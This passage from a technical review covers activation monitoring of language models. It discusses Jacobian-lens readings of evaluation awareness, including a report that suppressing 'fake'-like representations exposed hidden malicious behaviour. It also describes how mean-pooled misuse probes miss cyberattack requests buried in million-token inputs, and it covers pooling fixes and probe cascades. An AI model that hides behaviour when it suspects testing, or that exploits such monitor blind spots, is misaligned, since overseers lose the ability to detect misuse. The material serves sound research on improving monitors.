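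This weakens the evidence for the claim but doesn't refute it. A model might still process Chinese prompts in a form closer to English, and Chinese words from a Chinese lens wouldn't show that it computes in Chinese. The shared features fit a third possibility, that the model represents London in a form common to both languages and the lens's corpus helps determine which word the lens outputs.

Some of the earlier evidence came from the logit lens, which has no fitting corpus. The choice of fitting data therefore can't explain those results, although the logit lens has its own bias towards certain words. Experiments that change the model's activations would be more informative than either lens. He and colleagues suggest activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. This could test whether the layers that share features across languages support equivalent answers.

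### Scores that hardly depend on the corpus

Two other studies have reported that a Jacobian lens changes little with its fitting data. In one of them, *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used the lens to measure how stable a model's knowledge is. They asked about each of 4,411 facts and mathematics problems in several ways, changing the wording, format, context or language. They recorded the activation h just before the answer and multiplied it by the lens matrix J, but didn't convert the result into token scores.

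They then computed how far each item moved when the question changed. First they removed any shift common to all items, by fitting a map that could rotate, rescale and move the whole set. They divided the distance that remained by the typical distance between different items of the same type. If d is this ratio, averaged over the layers used, the stability score is

1 / (1 + d)

so an item that doesn't move at all scores 1. The default lens came from 128 sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile. When Shi and colleagues replaced the fitting corpus, the new scores had rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990 with the old ones. The lens did affect the scores, since the correlations fell to between 0.373 and 0.780 when they used raw activations or a simple projection in its place.

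The sensitivity analysis doesn't name the replacement corpora, so it is unclear whether any of them was in another language. More importantly, the stability score can't detect some changes that would alter every top token. Suppose a new corpus changes the lens matrix from J to cQJ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and c is a positive number. This multiplies all distances between items by c. Because d is a ratio of two of these distances, it stays the same, and the stability score doesn't change either. The top tokens can still change, because the unembedding matrix hasn't been rotated to match.

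Changing the sign of the language coordinate in the London example is a reflection of this kind. If a new corpus flipped that sign for every activation, the rank correlation would be exactly 1 even though every "London" had become 伦敦. Real changes of corpus won't be this neat, but a high correlation between stability scores doesn't imply that the lenses give the same words.

The other result comes from a vision paper, *JLD*, in which Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) used a lens fitted on the image model DINOv2 to build a measure of how different two images look to people. They computed the Jacobian J of the model's output with respect to early activations for each image, then averaged JᵀJ over the images instead of J. They kept the 64 of 384 directions with the largest average effect on the output. They compared two lenses by the overlap between their sets of directions, which is 1 if the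 sets span the same subspace and about 0.17 on average if they are random.

The standard lens was fitted on 100 photographs. Lenses fitted on 10, 25 and 50 photographs overlapped with it by 0.877, 0.916 and 0.963. Saini and colleagues also split the 100 photographs into two halves, and lenses fitted on either half overlapped with the standard lens by 0.935 to 0.963. Agreement with human judgements barely changed.

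These tests varied the sample but not the kind of image, since the photographs appear to come from one collection. They are closer to He and colleagues' comparison of two English lenses than to their comparison of English with Chinese. The standard lens was also fitted on the photographs from each half, which makes a high overlap more likely. Averaging JᵀJ discards the information that matters most for reading words. Rotating or reflecting the output by a matrix Q leaves JᵀJ unchanged, because (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ, so the average shows which changes to an activation affect the output but not what the output becomes.

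### Why refits agree within a language

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* offers a likely explanation for why a small sample is enough and why the language still matters. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, consider a small push to an activation along a direction v. They show that the length of Jv, which measures how strongly the lens responds to v, is a product of three numbers:

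‖Jv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the push's effect on the model's last layer. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. An effect that points in different directions in different contexts largely cancels in the average, so the lens favours directions with consistent effects.

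Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four open models, the lens's main directions had larger and more consistent effects on held-out text than random directions did. If a direction has much the same effect in every context, averaging over 10 contexts gives nearly the same result as averaging over 1,000. This would explain why Anthropic's lens needed so few prompts and why lenses fitted on two samples of English agree.

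However, the consistency ρ_c depends on which contexts are in the corpus. As another invented example, suppose a push raises the scores of English words by 1 in English contexts and lowers them by 1 in Chinese ones. The average effect is +1 in an all-English corpus and −1 in an all-Chinese one, and ρ_c is 1 in both. In an even mixture, the average effect and ρ_c are both 0. A lens fitted on either language alone would therefore make a language-specific effect look general. Taking more samples of the same language wouldn't expose the problem, because the effect is consistent within that language.

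On this account, the findings don't conflict. Recovery scores, stability scores and shared subspaces can stay nearly constant while the top token changes, because none of them depends much on which of two closely related words ranks first. The fitting corpus may hardly matter to a researcher who ranks models by an average, but it matters much more to one who draws a conclusion from a single token on a single transcript.

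### One lens for several versions of a model

Researchers often fit a lens once and then use it on text or models quite unlike those it was fitted on. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a single lens on the original Qwen3-8B and used it to read every model in the study.

Keeping the lens fixed ensures that any difference in readings between two versions of a model on the same text comes from a change in the activations. The disadvantage is that the lens still describes the original model's later layers. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the one where the lens is applied, the activations at that layer stay the same for a given text, and so do the readings, even if the model now behaves quite differently.

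Refitting the lens for each version would capture the change in the later layers, but a difference in readings could then come from either the activations or the lens. It would be more informative to take readings with and without refitting, and to repeat the fits with a second corpus. The study of refusal in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat used a similar design for dictionaries, varying the model and the text separately.

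*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fitted its lens on 24 generic texts containing step-by-step reasoning, each cut to 128 tokens, for a total of at most 3,072 tokens. For every token in a response, it counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words for falsity or confusion, such as "untrue" and "mistaken", then averaged the counts over the response and over many facts.

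The word list probably matters more than the small size of the corpus, since Anthropic's lens worked well with 10 prompts. The list contains 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones because the lens gives words in both languages for Qwen. If the list were only in English, a lens that gave the same concepts in Chinese would lower the score and make the model seem less aware that a statement was false. Including both languages protects against this, but it wouldn't help if fitting on a different corpus made the lens replace words about falsity with words about something else.

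### Lenses used on agent transcripts

Agent transcripts differ more from ordinary fitting text. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran transcripts from a stronger model through three smaller ones to find activation changes that would make the smaller models better agents. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work in a command line, and from a set of difficult academic questions answered with tools. For the lens, they used ready-made matrices from Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools.

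They applied the lens just before each of the agent's responses and looked up the ranks of the tokens that the recorded response went on to use. With a vocabulary of N tokens, each token in the response contributes

1 − (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

which is 1 for the top token and 0 for the last, and the score is the average. Du and colleagues used the score, along with other measurements, to match similar moments in successful and failed attempts. The difference between the matched moments gave them a direction to add to the smaller model's activations.

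This score should barely change if a word and its translation swap places in the ranking. If the recorded token falls from first to second place in a vocabulary of 150,000, its contribution drops by less than 0.00001. The score would be affected if many tokens fell far down the ranking, and the published performance figures can't rule that out because they measure the method as a whole. On Terminal-Bench, the full method solved 35 of 89 tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 30 for the unmodified agent and 32 for a simpler version without the matching step. With the other two models, the matching step added one and three solved tasks. The lens was only one part of that step, so these small gains are weak evidence about whether it suited the transcripts.

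The length of the fitting texts is another reason for caution. Anthropic's recipe uses 128-token sequences, so the average covers effects at most 127 tokens ahead. The unmodified Qwen3.6-27B agent processed about 595,000 input tokens per Terminal-Bench task, counting all its calls to the model. An early observation can influence an action thousands of tokens later, and short fitting texts contain no examples of that.

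### Readings of evaluation awareness

The choice of corpus could matter most when researchers use a lens to judge whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In alignment evaluations of Anthropic's models, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the output gave no sign of suspicion. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that suppressing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. This is better evidence than the words alone, because it shows that the representations affected what the model did. But the researchers got the directions to suppress from the lens, so a different corpus might have led them to suppress slightly different ones.

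*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests such readings on a model organism, a model built to have a known behaviour. It adds up the probability that the lens gives to lists of words about evaluation or deployment, and measures how well the totals separate cases with and without the behaviour. One list came from Anthropic's work, and the others varied in size. The range of layers also came from Anthropic's work, instead of being chosen using the paper's own labels. These precautions make it less likely that a good result depends on a lucky choice of list or layer, but they don't test whether it depends on the fitting corpus.

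He et al. proposed a direct test as future work. Researchers would fit several lenses on text in the same language and about the same kind of task, varying only how often it discusses oversight. They would then apply the lenses to identical activations and compare how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for one action over another. Because lenses could agree with one another and still fail to predict what the model does, researchers would separately change the signs of oversight in the prompt and check whether those contributions track the model's choices.

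Nobody appears to have published such an audit yet. It would need several samples of each corpus, so that researchers could tell an effect of oversight text from ordinary variation. Fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-9B with 100 prompts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one A40 graphics processor. Fitting five lenses on text that often mentions oversight and five on text that rarely does would therefore take about 110 hours, a moderate amount of computing for a model of this size.

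## Gemini's misuse probes: short training prompts, long inputs in use

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what goes wrong when probes are fitted to texts much shorter than the inputs they are used on, but studies that apply lenses to agent transcripts haven't measured this for lenses. The DeepMind team trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no long inputs, although Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks in very long ones.

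Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because an attacker and a security engineer may both ask how a vulnerability works, and both requests resemble everyday programming questions, which are far more common. The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and classified the input but not Gemini's reply.

### Training, threshold and test data

The team deliberately made the test set different from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds.

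| Kind of input | Fitting corpus | Threshold set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes, without coding | Yes, only coding |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding inputs | No | No | Yes |

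The test on short attacks involves the least shift from the fitting data. Security experts collected and labelled the attacks, and none appears in more than one of the three sets. The ordinary prompts are user traffic, taken from one Google product for the fitting corpus and from another for the other two sets. The team chose thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested on coding prompts, so that a good result couldn't come from tuning the threshold to the test data.

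Hard negatives test whether a probe reacts to the subject of security rather than to harm. One example is a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. In the multi-turn attacks, a user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several messages. The matching hard negatives develop similarly but never become malicious. The threshold set contains neither kind of conversation, and only 41 of the 3,175 inputs in the fitting corpus are multi-turn attacks.

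To build the long inputs, the team took a short request, asked Gemini to recall related code repositories on GitHub, and added their code until the input neared the maximum length. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team had 2,147 long attacks but left out 1,711 because the same requests appeared in the short training data, where a probe could have learned to recognise them.

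This construction isolates length well, since the request stays the same and only the surrounding code grows. It represents real misuse less well, because in a long agent session the harmful purpose may be spread over many steps rather than contained in one passage among unrelated files.

### How pooling dilutes a short attack

Pooling combines a probe's token scores into one. With sⱼ for the score of token j and n for the number of tokens, mean pooling gives

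(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose, as an invented example, that each token of a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, has a mean of 1.5 and triggers the alarm. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in an input of a million tokens, the mean is

(50 · 4 − 999,950 · 1) / 1,000,000 = −0.99975

A harmless input of the same length scores −1. The attack raises the mean by 0.00025, so any small difference between two codebases would change the mean more than the attack does, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help.

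Attention pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

(a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ), where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and q is a vector learned in training, so the probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight. If a harmful token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the short prompt scores 3.97. But in the long input, the 999,950 ordinary tokens together still outweigh the 50 harmful ones, so the score is −0.96.

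The attention probe would catch the long attack if it gave harmful tokens a little over 5,000 times the weight of ordinary ones. Training on short prompts barely rewards such a large weight, because raising it from 150 to 5,000 improves the score on the short prompt only from 3.97 to 4.00. A long training example would reward the larger weight.

Maximum pooling takes the highest token score, so it gives 4 for the attack at any length, but a single misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose one ordinary token in 100,000 scores 4 by chance. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, while a harmless input of a million tokens contains about ten such tokens and is almost certain to trigger it.

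Rolling-window pooling averages the scores within each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Ten harmful tokens in a row still average 4, but a lone misleading token among nine ordinary ones averages only (4 − 9)/10 = −0.5. The million tokens outside the window can't dilute the attack because they aren't part of its average. Some false alarms remain because misleading tokens cluster in real text, for instance in a file of security tests.

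*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an older alternative. At each token, it updates a running score by averaging it with the new token's score, then takes the highest value the running score reaches. Kramár and colleagues weighted the two equally. With that setting, one misleading token lifts the running score from −1 to 1.5. Because the average depends mostly on the last few tokens, it offers little more protection against false alarms in this example than a plain maximum.

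### Results on long inputs

For each design, the team trained probes from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on the threshold set. The last column of the table is a weighted average of all the test errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
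|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long inputs added to training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.14% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
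| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean-pooled probe caught two. This linear probe may have been weaker than necessary, since the team had tuned its training setup for larger probes. But the attention probe also failed on long inputs, though it missed only 10.0% of short attacks. Its errors on long inputs were all missed attacks, as the dilution account predicts. It flagged none of the 812 harmless long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that it raises too many alarms on such inputs.

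The maximum-pooling probes, by contrast, missed almost no long attacks but flagged between 7.8% and 82.1% of harmless long inputs. These probes score tokens along separate directions, called heads, and add up the maximum score from each head. More heads could give misleading tokens more chances to raise the total, but results also varied a lot between seeds, so the number of heads may not explain the wide range. Setting the thresholds on short prompts also leads to more false positives on long inputs, because the score tends to rise with length.

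An overall score can hide a failure on one kind of input. The plain attention probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, even though the probe missed 87.9% of long attacks. Flash Lite missed 55.4% of them, so long inputs are also a problem for some language-model classifiers. Deliberately disguised requests remained hard for both the probes and the language models.

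### Longer training data or better pooling

Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. The earlier misses evidently came from a lack of long training examples rather than from the probe's design. But training became 22 times as expensive, because activations for million-token inputs don't fit in the accelerators' memory and the team had to write software to move them in and out during training.

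The rolling-window probe, trained without any long data, missed seven of 231 attacks (3.0%), compared with about three for the probe trained on long data. That difference is too small to show that long training data is better. Both probes flagged about 1.2% of harmless long inputs. For an attack in one passage of a long input, changing the pooling therefore did nearly as well as changing the training corpus, which takes far more resources.

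The new pooling worked because engineers already knew how real inputs would differ from the training prompts. A rolling window builds in the assumption that harmful content sits in a short stretch of text and that the amount of text around it shouldn't matter. Without the window, a probe could learn this only from long examples. The window doesn't help in this way with differences that nobody anticipated. On public classification datasets where training and test data matched, plain attention did as well as any of the newer designs.

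Long inputs also influenced some of the probes indirectly. The team generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues describe this probe as trained only on short-context data, which is true of its weights, but the search used errors on long inputs to choose between designs.

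Probe design affected test error more than the random seed did. For a typical design, picking the best of 100 seeds instead of the median one reduced test error by 0.3 percentage points. The best design's median seed had a test error 3.9 points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe's. The top designs differed too little to rank with confidence.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both diverse training data and a suitable design. The multi-turn results support this only indirectly. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, and training on long inputs reduced the attention probe's misses only from 35.9% to 29.3%. Long training data fixed the problem with long inputs but helped much less with the others. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it was mostly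 responding to conversations about security.

More multi-turn training examples might help, since the fitting corpus had only 41 multi-turn attacks. The study doesn't establish this, because it isolates the effect of only one change to the training data, the addition of long inputs, while holding the probe design fixed. The team also didn't train the rolling-window probe on long inputs, which would show whether combining the two remedies helps more than either alone.

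### Passing uncertain inputs to a language model

A language model can judge inputs unlike anything in the probe's corpus, but running one on every request is expensive. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the rolling-window probe, at more than 10,000 times the cost. A cascade uses the cheap probe first and the language model only where the probe is unsure. It needs two thresholds:

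- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, accept the input;
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, flag the input;
- otherwise, let the language model decide.

A cascade that passed about 8% of inputs from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also match Flash's accuracy at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons. The team also plotted the trade-off between error and cost by trying many thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the best cascade look slightly better than it would on new inputs.

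*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests why combining a probe with a language-model classifier helps. It compares a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separately trained language-model classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The errors of the probe and a language-model classifier were more independent than those of two language-model classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each catch attacks that the other missed.

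However, a cascade can't correct an error that the probe makes with confidence. In the invented example, the long attack has a mean score of −0.99975 and a harmless input has −1. If the lower threshold is above these scores, the cascade accepts both without running the language model. If the threshold is below them, the cascade has to run the language model on nearly every long input, which it is meant to avoid. The probe's fitting data and pooling therefore limit what the system can catch.

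### The data behind production probes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use probe-first cascades, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers. Kramár and colleagues don't describe the data used to train the versions that Google deployed. For the comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. That refusal rate is weak evidence of how often the systems would raise false alarms on long agent sessions.

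Reflection AI, another developer, describes the training data for a similar probe in much more detail. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for the company's Beam model on 52,387 agent conversations. The conversations total 2.1 billion tokens, with a median length of 18,600 and a maximum of 221,200. Just over half come from deployment, and the rest from automated attack simulations and outside vendors.

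Alfano and colleagues also used finer labels than Kramár and colleagues, who gave each input a single label, even if it was a whole conversation. For the Beam probe, a language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled about a million of them separately. In matched tests, probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at ranking whole conversations by harm but much worse at finding the harmful chunk, which a monitor needs to do if it intervenes partway through a session.

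The Beam probe scores each token in turn, updating a small memory of the conversation as it goes, and raises an alarm if any score is high enough. This alarm rule, maximum pooling, had produced many false alarms in Google's tests, but the Beam probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. A version without memory flagged 0.65%, so memory wasn't the main reason for the low rate.

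The corpus is a more likely explanation. Training on the Beam data lowered the highest token scores in harmless chunks. A misleading token that occurs once in 100,000 tokens might appear only a few times in a small corpus of short prompts, but it would appear about 20,000 times in two billion tokens, giving training a good chance to correct its score. Alfano and colleagues also chose their thresholds on long conversations. Since the models, test data and thresholds all differ from Google's, the comparison can't separate these causes.

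In their experiments, the benefit of giving a probe memory depended on the amount of training data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, probes with and without memory located harmful chunks about equally well. With more chunks, the probe with memory did better than the one without, and it was still improving at about a million. Memory mattered less for classifying whole conversations. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe with memory caught 94.1% of harmful ones, compared with 92.7% for the probe without it.

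Even with this much long training data, every method tested performed worse as conversations grew longer. But the content of the conversations also changed with length, and only 29 test conversations reached 128,000 tokens before the chunk in question. The source of the data made a clearer difference. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the Beam probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated simulations and 72.7% of those from deployment.

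## Probes trained on synthetic conversations

Reflection AI could train its misuse probe on tens of thousands of agent conversations, but a team that wants to monitor something new often has few labelled examples or none, so it asks a language model to write some. The generated conversations may differ from the ones the monitor will read, and it isn't obvious how many are enough. In the experiments so far, a few dozen were nearly enough for some concepts, while others needed several hundred. For conversations in which a model calls tools, the probe stopped improving while it was still much worse than one trained on real examples.

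### Probes for high-stakes situations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training data. It first invented pairs of situations, such as a coastal town where a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste and a school where pupils have lost interest in composting. Then it wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles.

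When the team asked GPT-4o for messages directly, it relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. The two-step process was meant to prevent this, and the team also filtered out messages that were ambiguous or dominated by giveaway words. The training set had about 8,000 messages. A classifier that only counted words still labeled 88.9% of them correctly, associating "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" with low stakes. The finished probe also relied partly on such words. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the team deleted the word "emergency".

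The tests used six existing datasets: chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and ToolACE, a collection of conversations in which a model calls tools. Generated messages averaged 99 tokens, while the test set averages ranged from 23 to 804.

On held-out generated messages, the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. On the six test sets, an attention probe reading one layer of Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.916. This is about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as classifiers, and the probe uses roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter.

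GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test sets, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. The team checked 20 samples from each test set by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o labels high stakes at least as consistently as they do.

McKenzie and colleagues then continued training the probe on a small number of real examples, which they had set aside for four of the test sets. As few as 32 helped, and with more the probe outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on generated messages and then on real ones beat one trained on the real messages alone, by a wide margin when there were few real messages and by a little even with 256.

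### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how probes improve as the amount of generated data grows, and compared three concepts:

- *High-stakes* has the same meaning as before, with four of the same test sets.
- *Harmful* applies to a reply that could hurt someone if they followed it. It has four test sets, and three of them pair one request with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that only recognises dangerous topics scores 0.5.
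- *Instruction* applies to a reply that does what the user asked. Each of its six test sets contains a different way of failing, such as refusing for no reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, using two kinds of prompt. The general prompt contained a definition of the concept and an example. The detailed prompt added a paragraph describing the kind of conversation in each test set. Checkervarty trained probes mainly on layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, using 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws at each size. The table gives the AUROC with the detailed prompt, averaged over the four models that wrote the conversations. The last column gives the median half-gain size, which comes from a curve fitted to each test set's results.

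| Concept | 10 samples | 80 samples | 590 samples | Half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 22 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 164 |

The fitted curve has the form

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC after training on n samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve is heading for and k sets how steeply it rises. When n equals m, the fraction is exactly one half, so m is the half-gain size. As an example, suppose k is 1. With a half-gain size of 22, a probe trained on 80 samples has made 78% of its eventual improvement. With a half-gain size of 164, it has made only 33%.

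The curve gives separate estimates of how good the probe will eventually get (U) and how much data it takes to get there (m), which a single score mixes together. Checkervarty found that the two depend on different things. The choice of test set accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in the half-gain size, mostly because the sets belonged to different concepts. The generator, the type of prompt and the model being probed together accounted for less than 10%. However, the type of prompt affected the final level, especially for instruction, where probes trained on general prompts averaged only 0.71 after 590 samples.

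The individual half-gain sizes are rough because each fit estimates four numbers from only six or seven training-set sizes. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. But the difference between instruction and the other two concepts doesn't depend on the fit. When the detailed training data was cut from 590 samples to 80, high-stakes probes lost at most 0.024 and harmful probes at most 0.055, while instruction probes lost between 0.076 and 0.208.

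### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

The instruction concept has six test sets and the other concepts have four, so it might need more data because it includes more kinds of conversation, or because each kind is harder to learn. To test these explanations, Checkervarty made three versions of each detailed training set for every test set: one with only the test set's kind of conversation, one with the whole mixture, and one with everything except the test set's kind. Checkervarty also trained a probe on one kind of conversation and scored it on the other kinds in the same training data. This gives the transfer AUROC, T, which doesn't require a test set.

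The experiment also used real samples, which were spare examples from the same sources as the test sets. All figures in the table are medians.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Gain kept without own kind | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
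| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

Given conversations of the right kind, probes learned all three concepts quickly, with half-gain sizes between 7 and 17. Other kinds of conversation helped more with some concepts than with others. A high-stakes probe trained on the rest of the mixture could do almost as well on doctor–patient dialogues as one that had also trained on them, but an instruction probe could not make up for a missing kind so easily. An instruction probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure, probably because recognising a refusal doesn't help to identify an answer to the wrong question.

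With generated data, the instruction concept needed about ten times as many mixed samples as the other two concepts, but only 1.6 times as many when all the samples were of the right kind. On a logarithmic scale, poor coverage therefore explains 79% of the gap with generated data and 66% with real samples. This may also explain why 32 real samples were enough to help McKenzie and colleagues. If the half-gain size for samples of a high-stakes set's own kind is about 12, then 32 would bring most of the available improvement.

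Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of conversation. For all three concepts, the directions for different kinds were close to perpendicular. This was true even for high-stakes, where a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, so comparing the directions wouldn't have shown which concepts had probes that worked across kinds.

### Estimating the need in advance

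Let K be the number of kinds of conversation that a concept covers, and let R be the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for a single kind. If the kinds can fully replace each other, a mixed sample is worth as much as one of the right kind, and R is 1. If they can't replace each other at all, only one sample in K is useful, so the probe needs K times as many, and R is K. In the first case the transfer AUROC should be 1, and in the second it should be 0.5. Checkervarty's rule is the straight line between these two points:

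R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For high-stakes conversations, K is 4 and T is 0.98 on generated data, so the rule gives 1 + 2 · 3 · 0.02, or about 1.1. The median measured value across the test sets was 1.3. For harmful replies, the rule gives 1.8, compared with a measured 2.1. For instruction, where K is 6 and T is 0.80, it gives 3.0, less than half the measured 6.3.

The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 test sets with real samples, and on 8 of 13 with generated ones. Always guessing 2.5, a number chosen with hindsight, would have done almost as well (11 of 14 and 7 of 13), because R usually falls in a narrow range. T also doesn't help rank the test sets within one concept. The rule is better at telling a concept that needs little data from one that needs a lot, which is the main use Checkervarty recommends.

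The rule is also least accurate on generated data for a concept whose kinds don't transfer, which is where a team would most want to use it. For instruction, T was 0.80 on generated conversations and 0.59 on real ones. Perhaps conversations written by one model share a style that makes their labels transfer more easily between kinds. A team with only generated data would probably underestimate how much it needs. The rule also doesn't allow for R to exceed K, but on the test set where a model repeats its previous answer, the measured R was 32 and K is 6, so the other kinds seem to have interfered with learning the right one.

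### The tool-calling gap

ToolACE is the closest of these test sets to agentic traffic. Its system prompts list the available functions, and the model either calls one or asks for missing information. High-stakes probes trained on 590 conversations generated with the detailed prompt scored 0.82 on ToolACE and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other three sets. The ToolACE score was already 0.80 with 80 samples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap.

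In the curve fitted to the ToolACE results, the half-gain size for the mixture was about 13. If k is 1, 590 samples already give 98% of the improvement possible with this data, and ten times as many would add less than 0.01 to the AUROC. The remaining gap comes from U, which does not change when more data of the same kind increases n.

Real ToolACE samples raised U to at least 0.99. The probe's design and the model's activations were therefore good enough, and the problem was in the generated conversations. The detailed prompt had explicitly described tool-calling conversations, giving a tornado warning as a high-stakes example and the retrieval of last year's energy-consumption figures as a low-stakes one. But stakes in ToolACE often depend on less obvious context. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe also missed many high-stakes cases in ToolACE, describe an agent that supplies real-time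 trading information to a financial company, where even looking up a share price counts as high-stakes. A generator prompted with examples as obvious as a tornado warning will seldom produce cases like this, even if it generates many more conversations.

The labels may be part of the problem. A second language model audited contested ToolACE samples and rejected about a fifth of GPT-4o's labels, and Checkervarty suggests that such disagreements limit the score. But probes trained on real samples predicted GPT-4o's labels almost perfectly, so the rejected labels can't be random errors. They more likely follow a pattern that other models wouldn't reproduce when writing their own examples. In that case, those probes partly learned how GPT-4o labels tool calls, and the scores overstate the gap in recognising danger.

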